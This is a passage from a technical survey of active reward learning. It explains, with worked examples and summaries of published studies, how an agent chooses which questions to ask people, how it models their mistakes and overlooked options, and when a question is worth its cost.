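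The explanations had mixed effects in the simulations. With one neglected feature, they helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined. Someone who looks only at the distance to people gives no information about how to weigh that distance against the laptop. As answers accumulated, the weight of the named feature grew. The method caps the overall size of the weights, so the well-taught features lost influence.

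In the user study, 12 people tried the old and revised beliefs, each with and without explanations, and answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The revised belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload, but participants' rankings showed no significant preference among the four versions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The study conditions favoured the method because the researchers told participants which four goals to pursue and gave the robot a correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, where the robot had to predict that list, wrongly including a well-taught feature lowered the reward until enough new answers replaced the discarded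 information.

### Choosing whom to ask

Most methods treat the answers of many people as if they came from one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each person, or teacher, a separate β, which the agent knows in advance. The agent draws a random pair of options, calculates how accurate its belief would be on average after each teacher's answer, and asks the teacher whose answer would make it most accurate.

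The agent can often learn more by asking a less reliable teacher. Suppose it knows that A is better than B but thinks the gap is equally likely to be 1 point or 5. A teacher who never makes mistakes picks A in both cases, which reveals nothing about the gap. A teacher with β = 0.5 picks B 38% of the time if the gap is 1 point and 8% of the time if it is 5. If she picks B, the agent's probability that the gap is 1 point rises from 50% to 83%. Barnett and colleagues report that their method for selecting teachers did better than always asking the most rational one. They also prove that the agent's belief converges on the true reward as the number of random questions grows without limit, provided every teacher's β is positive and finite.

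The size of the gap matters if the agent has to decide, say, whether A is worth a detour that loses 3 points. If it only has to choose between A and B, the less reliable teacher's information is worthless. Barnett and colleagues rank teachers by how accurate they make the agent's belief, so their agent may seek information that can't change its decision. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) extends the problem to teachers who also differ in expertise and price, and lets the agent decide when to ask as well as whom.

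### People who are still learning what they want

All these models assume that the person already knows her reward. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs she doesn't know at first. In the paper's version, the person suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. The person then sees the payoff, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

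A robot can easily help a person who knows the payoffs and only occasionally suggests the wrong arm. It pulls the arm she has suggested most often, and the total expected loss stays finite however long they play. Chan and colleagues prove that the same robot can fail forever if the person is still learning the payoffs and always suggests the arm that has looked best so far.

In one example, her usual desk layout is worth 0.5 a day, and a new one is worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. She tries the new layout once, on a bad day, and never suggests it again. The robot treats each later choice of the old layout as new evidence, although these choices all result from that one bad day, and the pair lose an average of 0.2 a day from then on. Lowering β only slows the robot's mistake, because the model still treats her choices as independent given θ.

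The robot can avoid the trap by occasionally trying every arm, less and less often over time, so that the person sees enough of each. Chan and colleagues show that the share of bad choices then shrinks towards zero if the person most often suggests the arm with the best average so far. They also found that better learners aren't always easier to help. A person who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one never settles on the best arm by herself. But her suggestions reveal every payoff, and when payoffs are simply good or bad, a robot that knows her habit can do as well as the best possible player who sees the payoffs directly.

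### Options the person never considered

The general formula compares what a person did with what she could have done, and the agent may be wrong about what she could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. Beside it is a cheaper pack with more peanuts in a dull wrapper. A robot that thinks she considered both packs concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

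The researchers simulated such errors on small grids with a goal and patches of lava. In one case, the person assumed that a path had to end at the goal, so she demonstrated a long one that crossed lava. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but stopped elsewhere. The resulting mistake lost it 0.67 points, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

When the person's and the robot's choice sets were drawn at random, most errors left the robot's behaviour unchanged. Errors cancelled out on average when the person's best option belonged to both sets and one set contained the other. By far the largest losses came when the person's set lacked the best option and each set contained options that the other lacked. In the extreme case, her best option is the worst one in the robot's set, so the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

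A comparison question removes much of this risk because the robot shows the person both options, though she may still overlook one, as the shopper did. An open question that she answers in words carries the full risk, because the robot has to guess which other sentences she considered.

### Trusting answers too much

The three-action example shows what happens when the agent is wrong about accuracy. Suppose it assumes that answers are correct with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.6. It still takes A after "θ₁" and B after "θ₂", and collects 10 whenever the answer is correct. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6.0, less than the 7 it would get by taking A without asking. The agent values the question at 2.0, but following the answers actually lowers its expected payoff by 1.0, even before subtracting the question's cost.

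| Accuracy the agent assumes | True accuracy | Payoff it expects if it asks | Payoff it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

An agent that correctly assumes 0.6 takes A after either answer, so it gains nothing from the question and won't give up any reward to ask it. Too little trust can also reduce the agent's reward, as in the last row, where it misses a possible gain of 2.0. But an agent with too little trust never does worse than one that can't ask, while an agent with too much trust can.

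Asking more questions doesn't automatically correct the error. If the agent that assumes an accuracy of 0.9 hears "θ₂" twice, it becomes 97% sure of θ₂, when the true accuracy of 0.6 justifies only 49%. The overconfident agent will probably stop asking at that point, even though more answers could still help it.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about β through theory and experiments: overestimating it is particularly harmful, and inferring it from the person's behaviour helps to avoid this. The paper also found that a Boltzmann model with a learned β can stand in for models of many systematic biases. These results are compatible with *Human irrationality* (2021), even though in its simulations of a robot that always assumed the Boltzmann model, using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves. That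 robot used a fixed β of 10, which treats people as fairly reliable. When one simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and walked towards a nearby reward, the robot inferred that a more distant reward, which she hadn't seen, was not much better. A learned β would at least have let the robot give her choices less weight.

### Repairs and their limits

A simple protection against mistaken answers is to assume that some answers are random. Christiano and colleagues, who brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning, assumed that people follow the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and choose at random the other 10%. When β times the reward gap is 10, the Boltzmann model alone gives a wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single misclick can overturn what the agent has learned. With 10% random answers, the probability of a wrong answer never falls below 5%, and no single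 comparison can shift the odds between two values of θ by more than a factor of 19. This limits the effect of isolated mistakes, but a series of misleading answers can still lead the agent to the wrong reward.

The agent can also keep a belief about the response model. Suppose the agent in the three-action example considers accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9 equally likely. It still takes A after "θ₁", but after "θ₂" it chooses the safe action C. This earns 6.96 if the true accuracy is 0.6 and 8.34 if it is 0.9. The agent gives up some of the gain from a reliable person but loses almost nothing with an unreliable one. Its expected reward is 7.65, so the question is worth 0.65 instead of 2.0.

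Bıyık and colleagues work out this approach for δ and β. It takes much more computation because the agent needs a fresh set of samples of θ for every response model it considers. They also describe a faster version that treats θ and the response model as one large unknown, but it uses some of its questions to learn about the person's habits, which matter only for estimating θ. In both versions, the agent needs calibration questions to separate β from the size of the rewards, unless it has prior knowledge of one of them.

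Another fix varies β from question to question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β for comparisons in which a cognitive bias is likely to distort people's judgement, so that those answers count for less. The agent has to recognise such comparisons, and even when it does, a lower β doesn't change which response an answer favours. If people tend to pick the longer of two responses because it looks more thorough, the agent will still learn to favour length, only more slowly. To correct the bias, it would need to know how much of the preference for long responses is genuine. Comparisons alone can't settle that, because a real preference for length and a bias towards it produce the same answers.

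## How the next question is chosen

An agent with a belief about θ and a response model can calculate how likely each answer to a question is and what it would believe after hearing it. A scoring rule combines these into one number for the question. The agent scores every question it could ask, asks the one with the highest score, updates its belief and repeats. Nearly all the rules in use take this one-step approach. They differ mainly in whether they measure how much the agent learns about θ or how much better it will act.

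### Volume removal and information gain

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal to robotics in 2017. When an answer arrives, the agent multiplies the probability of each θ by P(answer | question, θ). Before rescaling, the results add up to less than one, and the missing part is the volume that the answer removed. Since the agent can't know which answer it will get, the score uses the one that removes least:

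volume removal = min E[1 − P(answer | question, θ)], over answers

With two possible answers, the score is the probability of the less likely one. A question therefore gets the highest possible score, 0.5, when the agent can't predict its answer at all. That works for a person who never makes mistakes, because such a question splits the agent's belief in half. But answers can also be unpredictable because the person has no preference, which is why two identical options get the top score. When Lindner and colleagues tried volume removal, it often got stuck, as Bıyık and colleagues had reported.

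Information gain subtracts the unpredictability that comes from the person:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)]

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). In the formula for the gain, the first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew θ. For two identical options, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero.

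The three-action example shows what information gain leaves out. Action A has a reward of 10 under θ₁ and 0 under θ₂, B has 0 under θ₁ and 10 under θ₂, and C has 6 under both. The agent assigns θ₁ a probability of 0.7. Suppose it can ask a person which θ is right, and the person answers correctly with probability 0.6. The agent expects to hear "θ₁" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The entropy of that prediction is 0.995 bits. The person's unreliability accounts for 0.971 bits of that, so the information gain is 0.024 bits.

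If the answer is "θ₁", the probability of θ₁ rises to 0.78 and A's expected payoff is 7.8. If the answer is "θ₂", the probability falls to 0.61 and A's expected payoff is 6.1, still above C's 6. The agent chooses A either way, so the question is worth nothing.

Ranking questions by information gain can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose everyone with θ₁ answers "no" to another question, and 4% of people with θ₂ answer "yes". The agent will hear "yes" only 1.2% of the time, but that answer proves θ₂. Switching from A to B then gains 10 points, so the question is worth 0.12 points on average, even though it provides slightly less information than the worthless one.

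| Question | Volume removal | Information gain, in bits | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which θ? (90% of answers correct) | 0.34 | 0.456 | 2.0 |
| Which θ? (60% of answers correct) | 0.46 | 0.024 | 0 |
| The question with a rare "yes" | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| Choose between two identical options | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A question's information gain limits its value. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a question's value of information can't exceed the range of possible payoffs times √(0.35 × information gain in bits). If payoffs range from 0 to 10, a question that provides 0.024 bits is worth at most about 0.9. An agent could use this bound to discard weak questions before doing any planning, but it would need another way to choose the best of those that remain.

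### Scoring questions by their effect on decisions

Ranking questions by their value of information would avoid these errors, but it takes a great deal of computation. For each candidate question, the agent has to find the best policy after every possible answer. With 1,000 candidate comparisons, each with two possible answers, the agent has to solve 2,000 planning problems before asking one question. Daniel and colleagues published a rule in 2015 that scores questions by how much their answers would change the current policy. Lindner and colleagues found that it took too much computation to run in their larger environments. Also, in cases like Boutilier's example, where no single answer can change the decision but several together can, every question has a one-step value of zero, so the agent can't rank them.

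Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier found a shortcut in 2010 for questions that ask a person to pick a favourite from a short list. Suppose the agent hands her a list S of policies and carries out whichever she picks. If she always picks the best one for her, the list is worth

E[ max G(π, θ) ], over policies π in S

They proved that the list with the highest value as a recommendation is also the best choice question. In the three-action example, the list of A and B is worth 10, A and C 8.8, and B and C 7.2. The best question with two options is therefore "A or B?", and its value of information is 10 − 7 = 3.

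The proof uses the same replacement as the theorem that Zhang and colleagues adapted. If the agent would follow a different policy after hearing her choice, it could have put that policy on the list instead. The best list cannot be improved by such a swap, so asking about it is worth no more than recommending it.

The agent can calculate the value of a list without updating its belief for each answer. If payoffs are never negative, it can also build the list one option at a time, always adding the option that helps most, and get at least 63% of the best possible value. Viappiani and Boutilier derived bounds on how much the shortcut can lose when people make mistakes.

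Another way to simplify the problem is to look for two values of θ that call for very different behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* describes such a method, which Nils Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2020. For each pair θ and θ′, with best policies π and π′, it computes

P(θ) × P(θ′) × [ G(π, θ) − G(π′, θ) + G(π′, θ′) − G(π, θ′) ]

The bracket adds the regret from acting on θ′ when θ is true to the regret from acting on θ when θ′ is true. The agent finds the pair with the highest score and asks the person to compare the two behaviours. In the three-action example, the score for A against B is 0.7 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.2.

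This maximum-regret score gives priority to mistakes that matter, but computing it requires a fast way to find the best behaviour for any reward function. It also leaves out compromises such as action C, which isn't the best choice under either θ. If C gave a reward of 9 instead of 6, an agent that didn't ask would take C and could lose at most 1 point. A perfectly reliable answer would then be worth 1 instead of 3, but the score would still be 4.2.

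### Information about the right quantity

Several methods calculate information gain about something closer to the decision than θ. Lindner and colleagues' Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) uses the difference in return between two policies. An agent that instead tried to learn which policy is best would need a probability for every possible policy, and it might use questions to distinguish policies that are almost equally good.

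IDRL begins by drawing several reward functions from the belief and finding a good policy for each. These candidate policies are the ones that could plausibly turn out to be best. The method then takes two steps:

1. Find the candidates π₁ and π₂ for which the difference G(π₁) − G(π₂) is most uncertain.
2. Ask the question with the highest information gain about that difference.

In the earlier food-collecting example, both plausible routes pass the cherry, so its reward cancels out of the difference between their total rewards. Suppose the foods' rewards are independent and each has a variance of 1. One route also passes the apple and the other the corn, so the difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces this to 1, while a rating of the cherry or the pear leaves it at 2.

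For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues model the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar states tend to have similar rewards. They then ask the question that leaves the least variance in the return difference. They tested this on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", which had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement, and each method could ask 20 questions.

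| How the clips were chosen | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
| IDRL, new candidate policies after each answer | 2.4 | 2.2 | About 40 hours |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed once | 7.6 | 12 | About 20 hours (swimmer), 10 hours (ant) |

Choosing questions at random or by information gain about the reward wasted many of them, because both methods spread questions over the whole corridor. IDRL first asked about clips near the start, where the robot's early policies spent their time, and then about clips further along as the robot learned to walk or swim. Its reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL needed fewer questions but a great deal of computing, so it makes sense only where a person's time is scarcer than computing.

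IDRL's advantage was less consistent in other tests. In a driving simulator, it did only a little better than information gain. In eight movement tasks, each using neural networks and 1,400 simulated comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than choosing questions at random in a few tasks. Lindner and colleagues suspect much of this variation came from which clips were available to ask about.

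IDRL avoids questions about irrelevant parts of the reward, but unlike value of information, it can still favor a question whose answer is too weak to change the decision. In the three-action example, the difference between A and B is +10 under θ₁ and −10 under θ₂, so learning this difference is the same as learning θ. The question with 60% correct answers would therefore score 0.024 bits again.

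### Asking until the policy is reliable

In some tasks the goal is a policy that is unlikely to be badly wrong. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a policy whose regret stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The agent learns from demonstrations. For each question, it chooses a starting state and asks the expert to show what to do from there.

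For every state and every alternative action, the agent considers how much return it loses by following its current policy instead. It sorts this loss into three classes: zero, small, and at least ε(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It then scores a possible demonstration by how much information it expects to gain about these classes, a score called PAC-EIG. An agent that already knows which action is best therefore has little reason to ask how much better that action is.

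Bajgar and colleagues prove that this method eventually produces a reliable policy, even if the expert makes mistakes. Until the policy meets the standard, there is some state where it may be making a serious error, and a demonstration there provides at least a fixed amount of information. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by that amount gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations. The limit is extremely loose. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves, a β of 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ both 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion.

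In simulations the method needed far fewer questions. On random 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting squares, a variant that weights each state by how often the policy visits it met the 0.1 standard by the 50th question, and its actual regret fell to zero. Each question asked for a single action. The unweighted version did about as well as information gain about the reward, so the improvement came from the weighting. On 8 × 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, information gain about the reward and information gain about regret performed about equally well. Focusing on decisions seems to help most when large parts of the environment don't matter. Each test used only 16 random environments and simulated experts.

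Bajgar and colleagues also show how an agent can get stuck. An earlier method requests demonstrations from the states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. They built a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally bad, so the expert acts at random and her actions stay unpredictable however many demonstrations the agent sees. The earlier method asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful, for the same reason that volume removal favours identical options. PAC-EIG and information gain about the reward both found an optimal policy within ten questions in all 16 runs.

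### When the reward has to work somewhere else

IDRL learns only what the current environment requires, so Lindner and colleagues accept that it may be a poor choice for an agent that will use the reward in other environments. Information gain about all of θ has the opposite problem, because it gives full weight to a parameter that matters in only a handful of situations.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* lets the designer specify which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(θ, θ′) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave, and the agent asks the question with the highest

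Σ P(answer) × E[ f(θ, θ′) | answer ]

Here θ and θ′ are independent draws from the belief after the answer. If every remaining candidate ranks the trajectories the same way, the agent has nothing more to learn about the ranking, even if the candidates assign very different reward values. The paper tests three measures of similarity: whether two rewards predict the same answers to comparisons, whether they rank trajectories alike, and a published distance called EPIC, which ignores changes to a reward that can't affect the best policy. The designer can calculate similarity on situations from the environment where the agent will work, even if all the questions come from a different environment. A particular choice of f gives ordinary information gain as a special case.

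In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient. The questions showed one make of arm, but the learned reward had to work for another. In a second experiment, the agent asked about the writing quality of comments in a Reddit forum on pet health and had to predict preferences in a Reddit forum on philosophy. In both, and in a third test with artificial data, the new scores beat information gain by up to 85% on the measures they were designed to improve. Simulated people gave all the answers, and about 95% of the answers were consistent with the true reward.

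In the Reddit test, the score designed to predict answers surprisingly did better at matching rankings than the score designed for rankings. The paper suggests this may be because questions were chosen one at a time, since the ranking score had been ahead after the first few. Choosing questions this way can produce a poor sequence even when the score measures exactly the right goal.

### Asking people to choose a reward function

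The options in a question can also be reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from the way engineers usually write a reward function, which is to try a version, watch the agent, and adjust the numbers until it behaves well.

Their example is a program that buys plane tickets for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 non-stop flight, from a practice list. The program never makes a mistake over overnight flights on that list, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys the wrong ticket from another list.

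The method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One makes the program buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the ticket she would want, but her choice reveals how she feels about flying overnight. The response model is the Boltzmann model again:

P(Alice picks w | θ) ∝ exp(β × expected return, under θ, of the behaviour that w produces)

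Alice doesn't have to judge the numbers in w, as long as she can see what each version makes the program do. The agent picks the set of candidates with the highest information gain about θ.

Offering fewer candidates per question can reveal more in the long run. If Alice picks the best of ten reward functions and never makes a mistake, there are ten possible answers, and asking her again adds no information. A series of questions about pairs can establish the complete order of all ten, out of about 3.6 million possible orders. In the simulations, larger sets led to faster learning at first but could make the final result worse.

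Mindermann and colleagues also propose a question in which Alice adjusts the weights of a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the agent fixes all the others. They tested their methods on ticket buying and navigating a grid, with 20 questions each and a million possible true rewards in most tests. The agent often recovered the true reward exactly, and it had lower regret in new environments than an agent that learned from a single choice among all the candidates. A simulated Alice gave all the answers, using the same response model that the agent assumed.

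### Choosing the kind of question

A robot that can ask for several kinds of feedback needs a common score to compare them. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets a robot choose among four kinds: a demonstration, a correction of one trajectory, a comparison of two, or a yes-or-no verdict on one. It treats every possible answer as accepting some trajectories and rejecting others. A person who gives a demonstration, for instance, accepts that trajectory and rejects every other one they could have shown. This lets the robot compute the probability of each answer from the Boltzmann model, find the best question of each kind, and ask whichever of these has the highest information gain.

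The best kind of question changed as the robot learned. In one simulated task, the robot asked for corrections in its first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to comparisons. In the other three, it asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons, the same order that Jeon and colleagues had found useful. When the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, further demonstrations would have looked nearly identical. In that setting, INQUIRE beat every method that used only one kind of feedback. INQUIRE also had the best average performance across all the tasks.

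The robot can also account for the person's effort. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a verdict at 5, and divided each information gain by the logarithm of the cost. This made the robot ask for more verdicts. The logarithm shrinks the differences between costs: a demonstration has four times the cost of a verdict but needs only 1.86 times as much information to be chosen. Multiplying every cost by ten lowers that factor to 1.35, so changing the unit of cost can change which question the robot asks.

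The robot also used the same β for all four kinds of feedback. The teachers in these tests were programs, and real people may be much more reliable at comparing two trajectories than at demonstrating one. If so, using one β for both would distort the robot's choice between asking for a comparison and asking for a demonstration.

### Where the candidates come from

Scoring can identify the best question only among the candidates available. A thousand recorded trajectories allow 499,500 pairwise comparisons, but if all the trajectories cross the same kind of ground, no comparison can show which kinds of ground a person prefers. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) describes CRED, a method that generates new candidates for a delivery robot. CRED draws several reward functions from the belief, computes a route for each,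 and looks for the pair of routes with the highest information gain. It also changes the imagined environment, for example by turning grass into gravel, and searches for the version that produces the most informative pair.

With ten simulated users, CRED converged on the true reward within 15 questions, while the next best method needed about 25 and did not always converge. In new grid environments, CRED's final policies collected on average 0.7% less reward than the best possible policies. The best baseline, which compared randomly generated routes, fell short by 4.4%. The two parts of CRED depended on each other. Without the redesigned environments, its shortfall was 4.5%, about the same as the baseline's. On real street maps, the random routes came within 0.3% of the best possible reward, which left little room for improvement.

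### How a neural network can know what it doesn't know

All the information scores need a spread of plausible reward functions, which a neural network trained in the usual way doesn't provide. The most common remedy is an ensemble. The researcher trains several networks on the same answers from different starting points, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. With M networks, the information gain of a comparison is approximately

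(1/M) Σ P(answer | θ) × log₂[ P(answer | θ) / average P(answer) ], summed over networks θ and answers

Suppose three of five networks predict a 90% chance that the person will choose option A, and the other two predict 10%. Their average prediction is 58%, which is very uncertain, and the information gain from asking is 0.51 bits. If all five predict 50%, the average is even more uncertain, but the gain is zero because all five make the same prediction, that the person has no clear preference.

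Ensembles are slow because every network has to be retrained as answers come in. Five networks are also a small sample. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which uses one network instead of several. The method first trains this network on a small set of answers and records how its weights move during training. It then keeps only the 200 directions in which the weights moved most, so 200 numbers describe each version of the network it considers.

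An extended Kalman filter maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over these 200 numbers. After each answer, it updates the distribution using a straight-line approximation of the response model, without revisiting earlier answers. Storing how the 200 numbers vary together takes a table of 40,000 entries, whereas a network with 5,000 weights would need 25 million. The agent can draw as many reward models from the distribution as it needs.

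Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and finding a way through a maze. They let each method ask 60 questions and repeated each test 12 times. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as the others and ran about five times faster than an ensemble. It still led when every method used only five reward models. Of the scores they tried for choosing questions, only information gain made every method do at least as well as it did when choosing questions at random.

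But better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the actively learned rewards all performed about the same, equal to or slightly below those trained on the true reward. The simulated person also had consistent preferences. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted answers well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the people. A single bell-shaped distribution can't represent two groups that want opposite things. Zhou and Biyik also don't know whether the method will work for reward models as large as today's language models.

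### When every question is a physical trial

Most of these methods assume that the agent can predict what each option will do. A robotic device that helps someone walk can't, because the same setting may tire one person and help another. The user has to try a setting before its effect is known. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) therefore have the agent learn how control settings affect this user and, at the same time, which effects the user prefers. For each question, the user tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one.

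Ordinary information gain can select a setting because of an effect that the agent has predicted wrongly. Park and Collins propose a score called boundary lookahead. The agent first collects a set of settings that it can't yet rank against the current one, and for which more trials would improve its predictions. This set marks the boundary between what the user prefers and what she doesn't. Let U be the average information still to be gained from comparisons across the set. The score of a trial is

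U now − E[U after the trial]

The expectation covers both the trial's physical effect and the user's answer, so a trial can score well by clarifying the user's preferences, improving the agent's predictions of physical effects, or both.

The researchers tested the score on 30 simulated users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes. The simulations included measurement noise and users who gradually adapted to the device. The goal was to predict, with an error of at most 10%, which of two outcomes a user would prefer. On average, this took 958 questions when trials were chosen at random, 563 with information gain, and 413 with boundary lookahead. Park and Collins read these numbers off the average learning curves. At two minutes per trial, boundary lookahead would take nearly 14 hours, about 18 hours less than random choice.

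Much of that effort went into distinctions that hardly affect the user. The test weighted four sizes of reward gap equally, so half the comparisons were between outcomes with nearly equal rewards. On the half with larger gaps, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 questions, or less than two hours of trials.

Information gain did well when preferences depended on only a few outcomes, but it lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew. At the largest number tested, it needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that with so many outcomes, there are always regions where the agent's candidate reward functions make conflicting predictions. Choosing questions by information gain can lead the agent to ask about those regions even if they have little to do with most of the user's choices.

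After 1,000 questions, boundary lookahead and information gain led to about equally good final recommendations when the agent could choose from the full range of settings. Boundary lookahead did better when the agent had to apply what it had learned to 210 different sets of restrictions on the controls, as it might after a change of device. Leaving out an outcome that the user cared about did much more damage than including one she didn't. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on people.

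## What a question costs and when to stop asking

The scores in the previous section rank questions, but even the highest-scoring question is worth asking only if its value exceeds the question cost c.

### What the cost stands for

Sometimes c is a sum of money. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap, but paying doctors to evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. Suppose the better one is worth £20 more per patient, and 1,000 future patients will receive one or the other. Even a perfect answer is worth at most £20,000, the price of four evaluations. With a million future patients, it could be worth up to £20 million, far more than four evaluations would cost.

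Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with costly reward observations*, have content moderation in mind, where reliable labels come from paid human reviewers. When a website asks its users for ratings, the main drawback is that it annoys them. Krueger and colleagues point out that a person who has to be ready to answer at any moment gives up time even when the agent asks nothing. A fixed cost per question leaves out this standby time, so they suggest a cost that depends on the situation, which the person could set as the work goes on. They also assume that every answer arrives immediately. An agent that acts much faster than a person can't rely on this, and it loses time while it waits.

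In experiments, researchers usually set the query cost c by hand. Krueger and colleagues tried 1, 2, 10 and 50, and Schulze and Evans used 0.5. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the rewards. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in which the agent incurs a cost to observe its state but observes its reward at no cost. The cost was 0.01 per measurement both in a task where reaching the goal earns 1 and in a taxi task where dropping off a passenger earns 20, so it was twenty times smaller relative to the reward in the taxi task.

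### A stopping rule based on information

Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost of a question from its information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest net score and stops when that score is negative. The cost can differ from question to question. In their main test, they charged less for questions that are easy to interpret because the two options differ mainly in one feature:

c(Q) = ε − (largest difference in any feature) + (second-largest difference)

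A question comparing two routes costs ε − 2 if they differ by 3 units in clearance and 1 in speed, and ε if they differ by 3 units in both.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal for maximising information minus cost. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an answer adds, on average, no more information after other answers than it would have added on its own. So if even the best next question is expected to yield less information than it costs, any series of further questions will too.

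That argument covers lists of a fixed length. An agent that decides after each answer whether to ask another question can sometimes do better. Suppose it is 95% sure of θ₁, people answer correctly nine times in ten, and a question costs 0.13 bits. One question provides only 0.115 bits on average, so under the rule the agent stops. But if the answer is "θ₂", which happens 14% of the time, the agent becomes much less certain, and a second question provides 0.47 bits. An agent that asks once, and asks again only after "θ₂", gains 0.18 bits on average at a cost of 0.15 bits.

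Someone also has to choose ε, and the tests show how awkward it is to express a question's cost in bits. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users whose true preferences they knew, so they could see when the robot's estimates stopped improving. For each user, they found the ε that would have ended the questions at that point, then tested the average on 100 new simulated users. In all four tasks, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. A flat cost of ε per question worked similarly well. Because this method bases the cost on when learning levels off, it doesn't account for how tired or busy a person is.

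### Why looking one question ahead stops too early

Each additional answer adds less information than the one before, but it doesn't always add less reward. As in Boutilier's example, a first answer can add no reward by itself and still make a second one valuable.

In the three-action example, the agent is 70% sure of θ₁ and takes A unless the answers favour B or the safe action C, which has a payoff of 6. If people answer correctly with probability 0.6, a single answer can't change that choice. But two answers of "θ₂" lower the probability of θ₁ to 0.51. A is then worth only 5.1, so the agent switches to C and gains 0.9. This happens 22% of the time, so the pair of questions is worth 0.20, although the first question alone is worth 0.

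At a cost of 0.12 per question, the agent's result depends on how far ahead it plans.

| Plan | Average number of questions | Gain before costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask one question | 1 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Ask a second question only if the first answer is "θ₂" | 1.46 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Ask until "θ₁" is one answer ahead or "θ₂" is six ahead | 4.96 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

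Under a one-step rule, the agent never asks, because a single question is worth 0 and costs 0.12. An agent that commits to two questions loses 0.04, because it asks the second even when the first answer is "θ₁" and no second answer would change its action. This happens in 54% of cases, and skipping the second question in those cases makes asking worthwhile.

The last row shows the best plan when the agent may ask any number of questions. Its gain is ten times as large because more answers can make the agent sure enough of θ₂ to take B, whereas two answers at this accuracy never can. If a question costs more than about 0.18, no plan is worth starting. Between 0 and 0.18, the one-step rule misses a gain that an agent planning further ahead would collect.

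### Paying to see the reward

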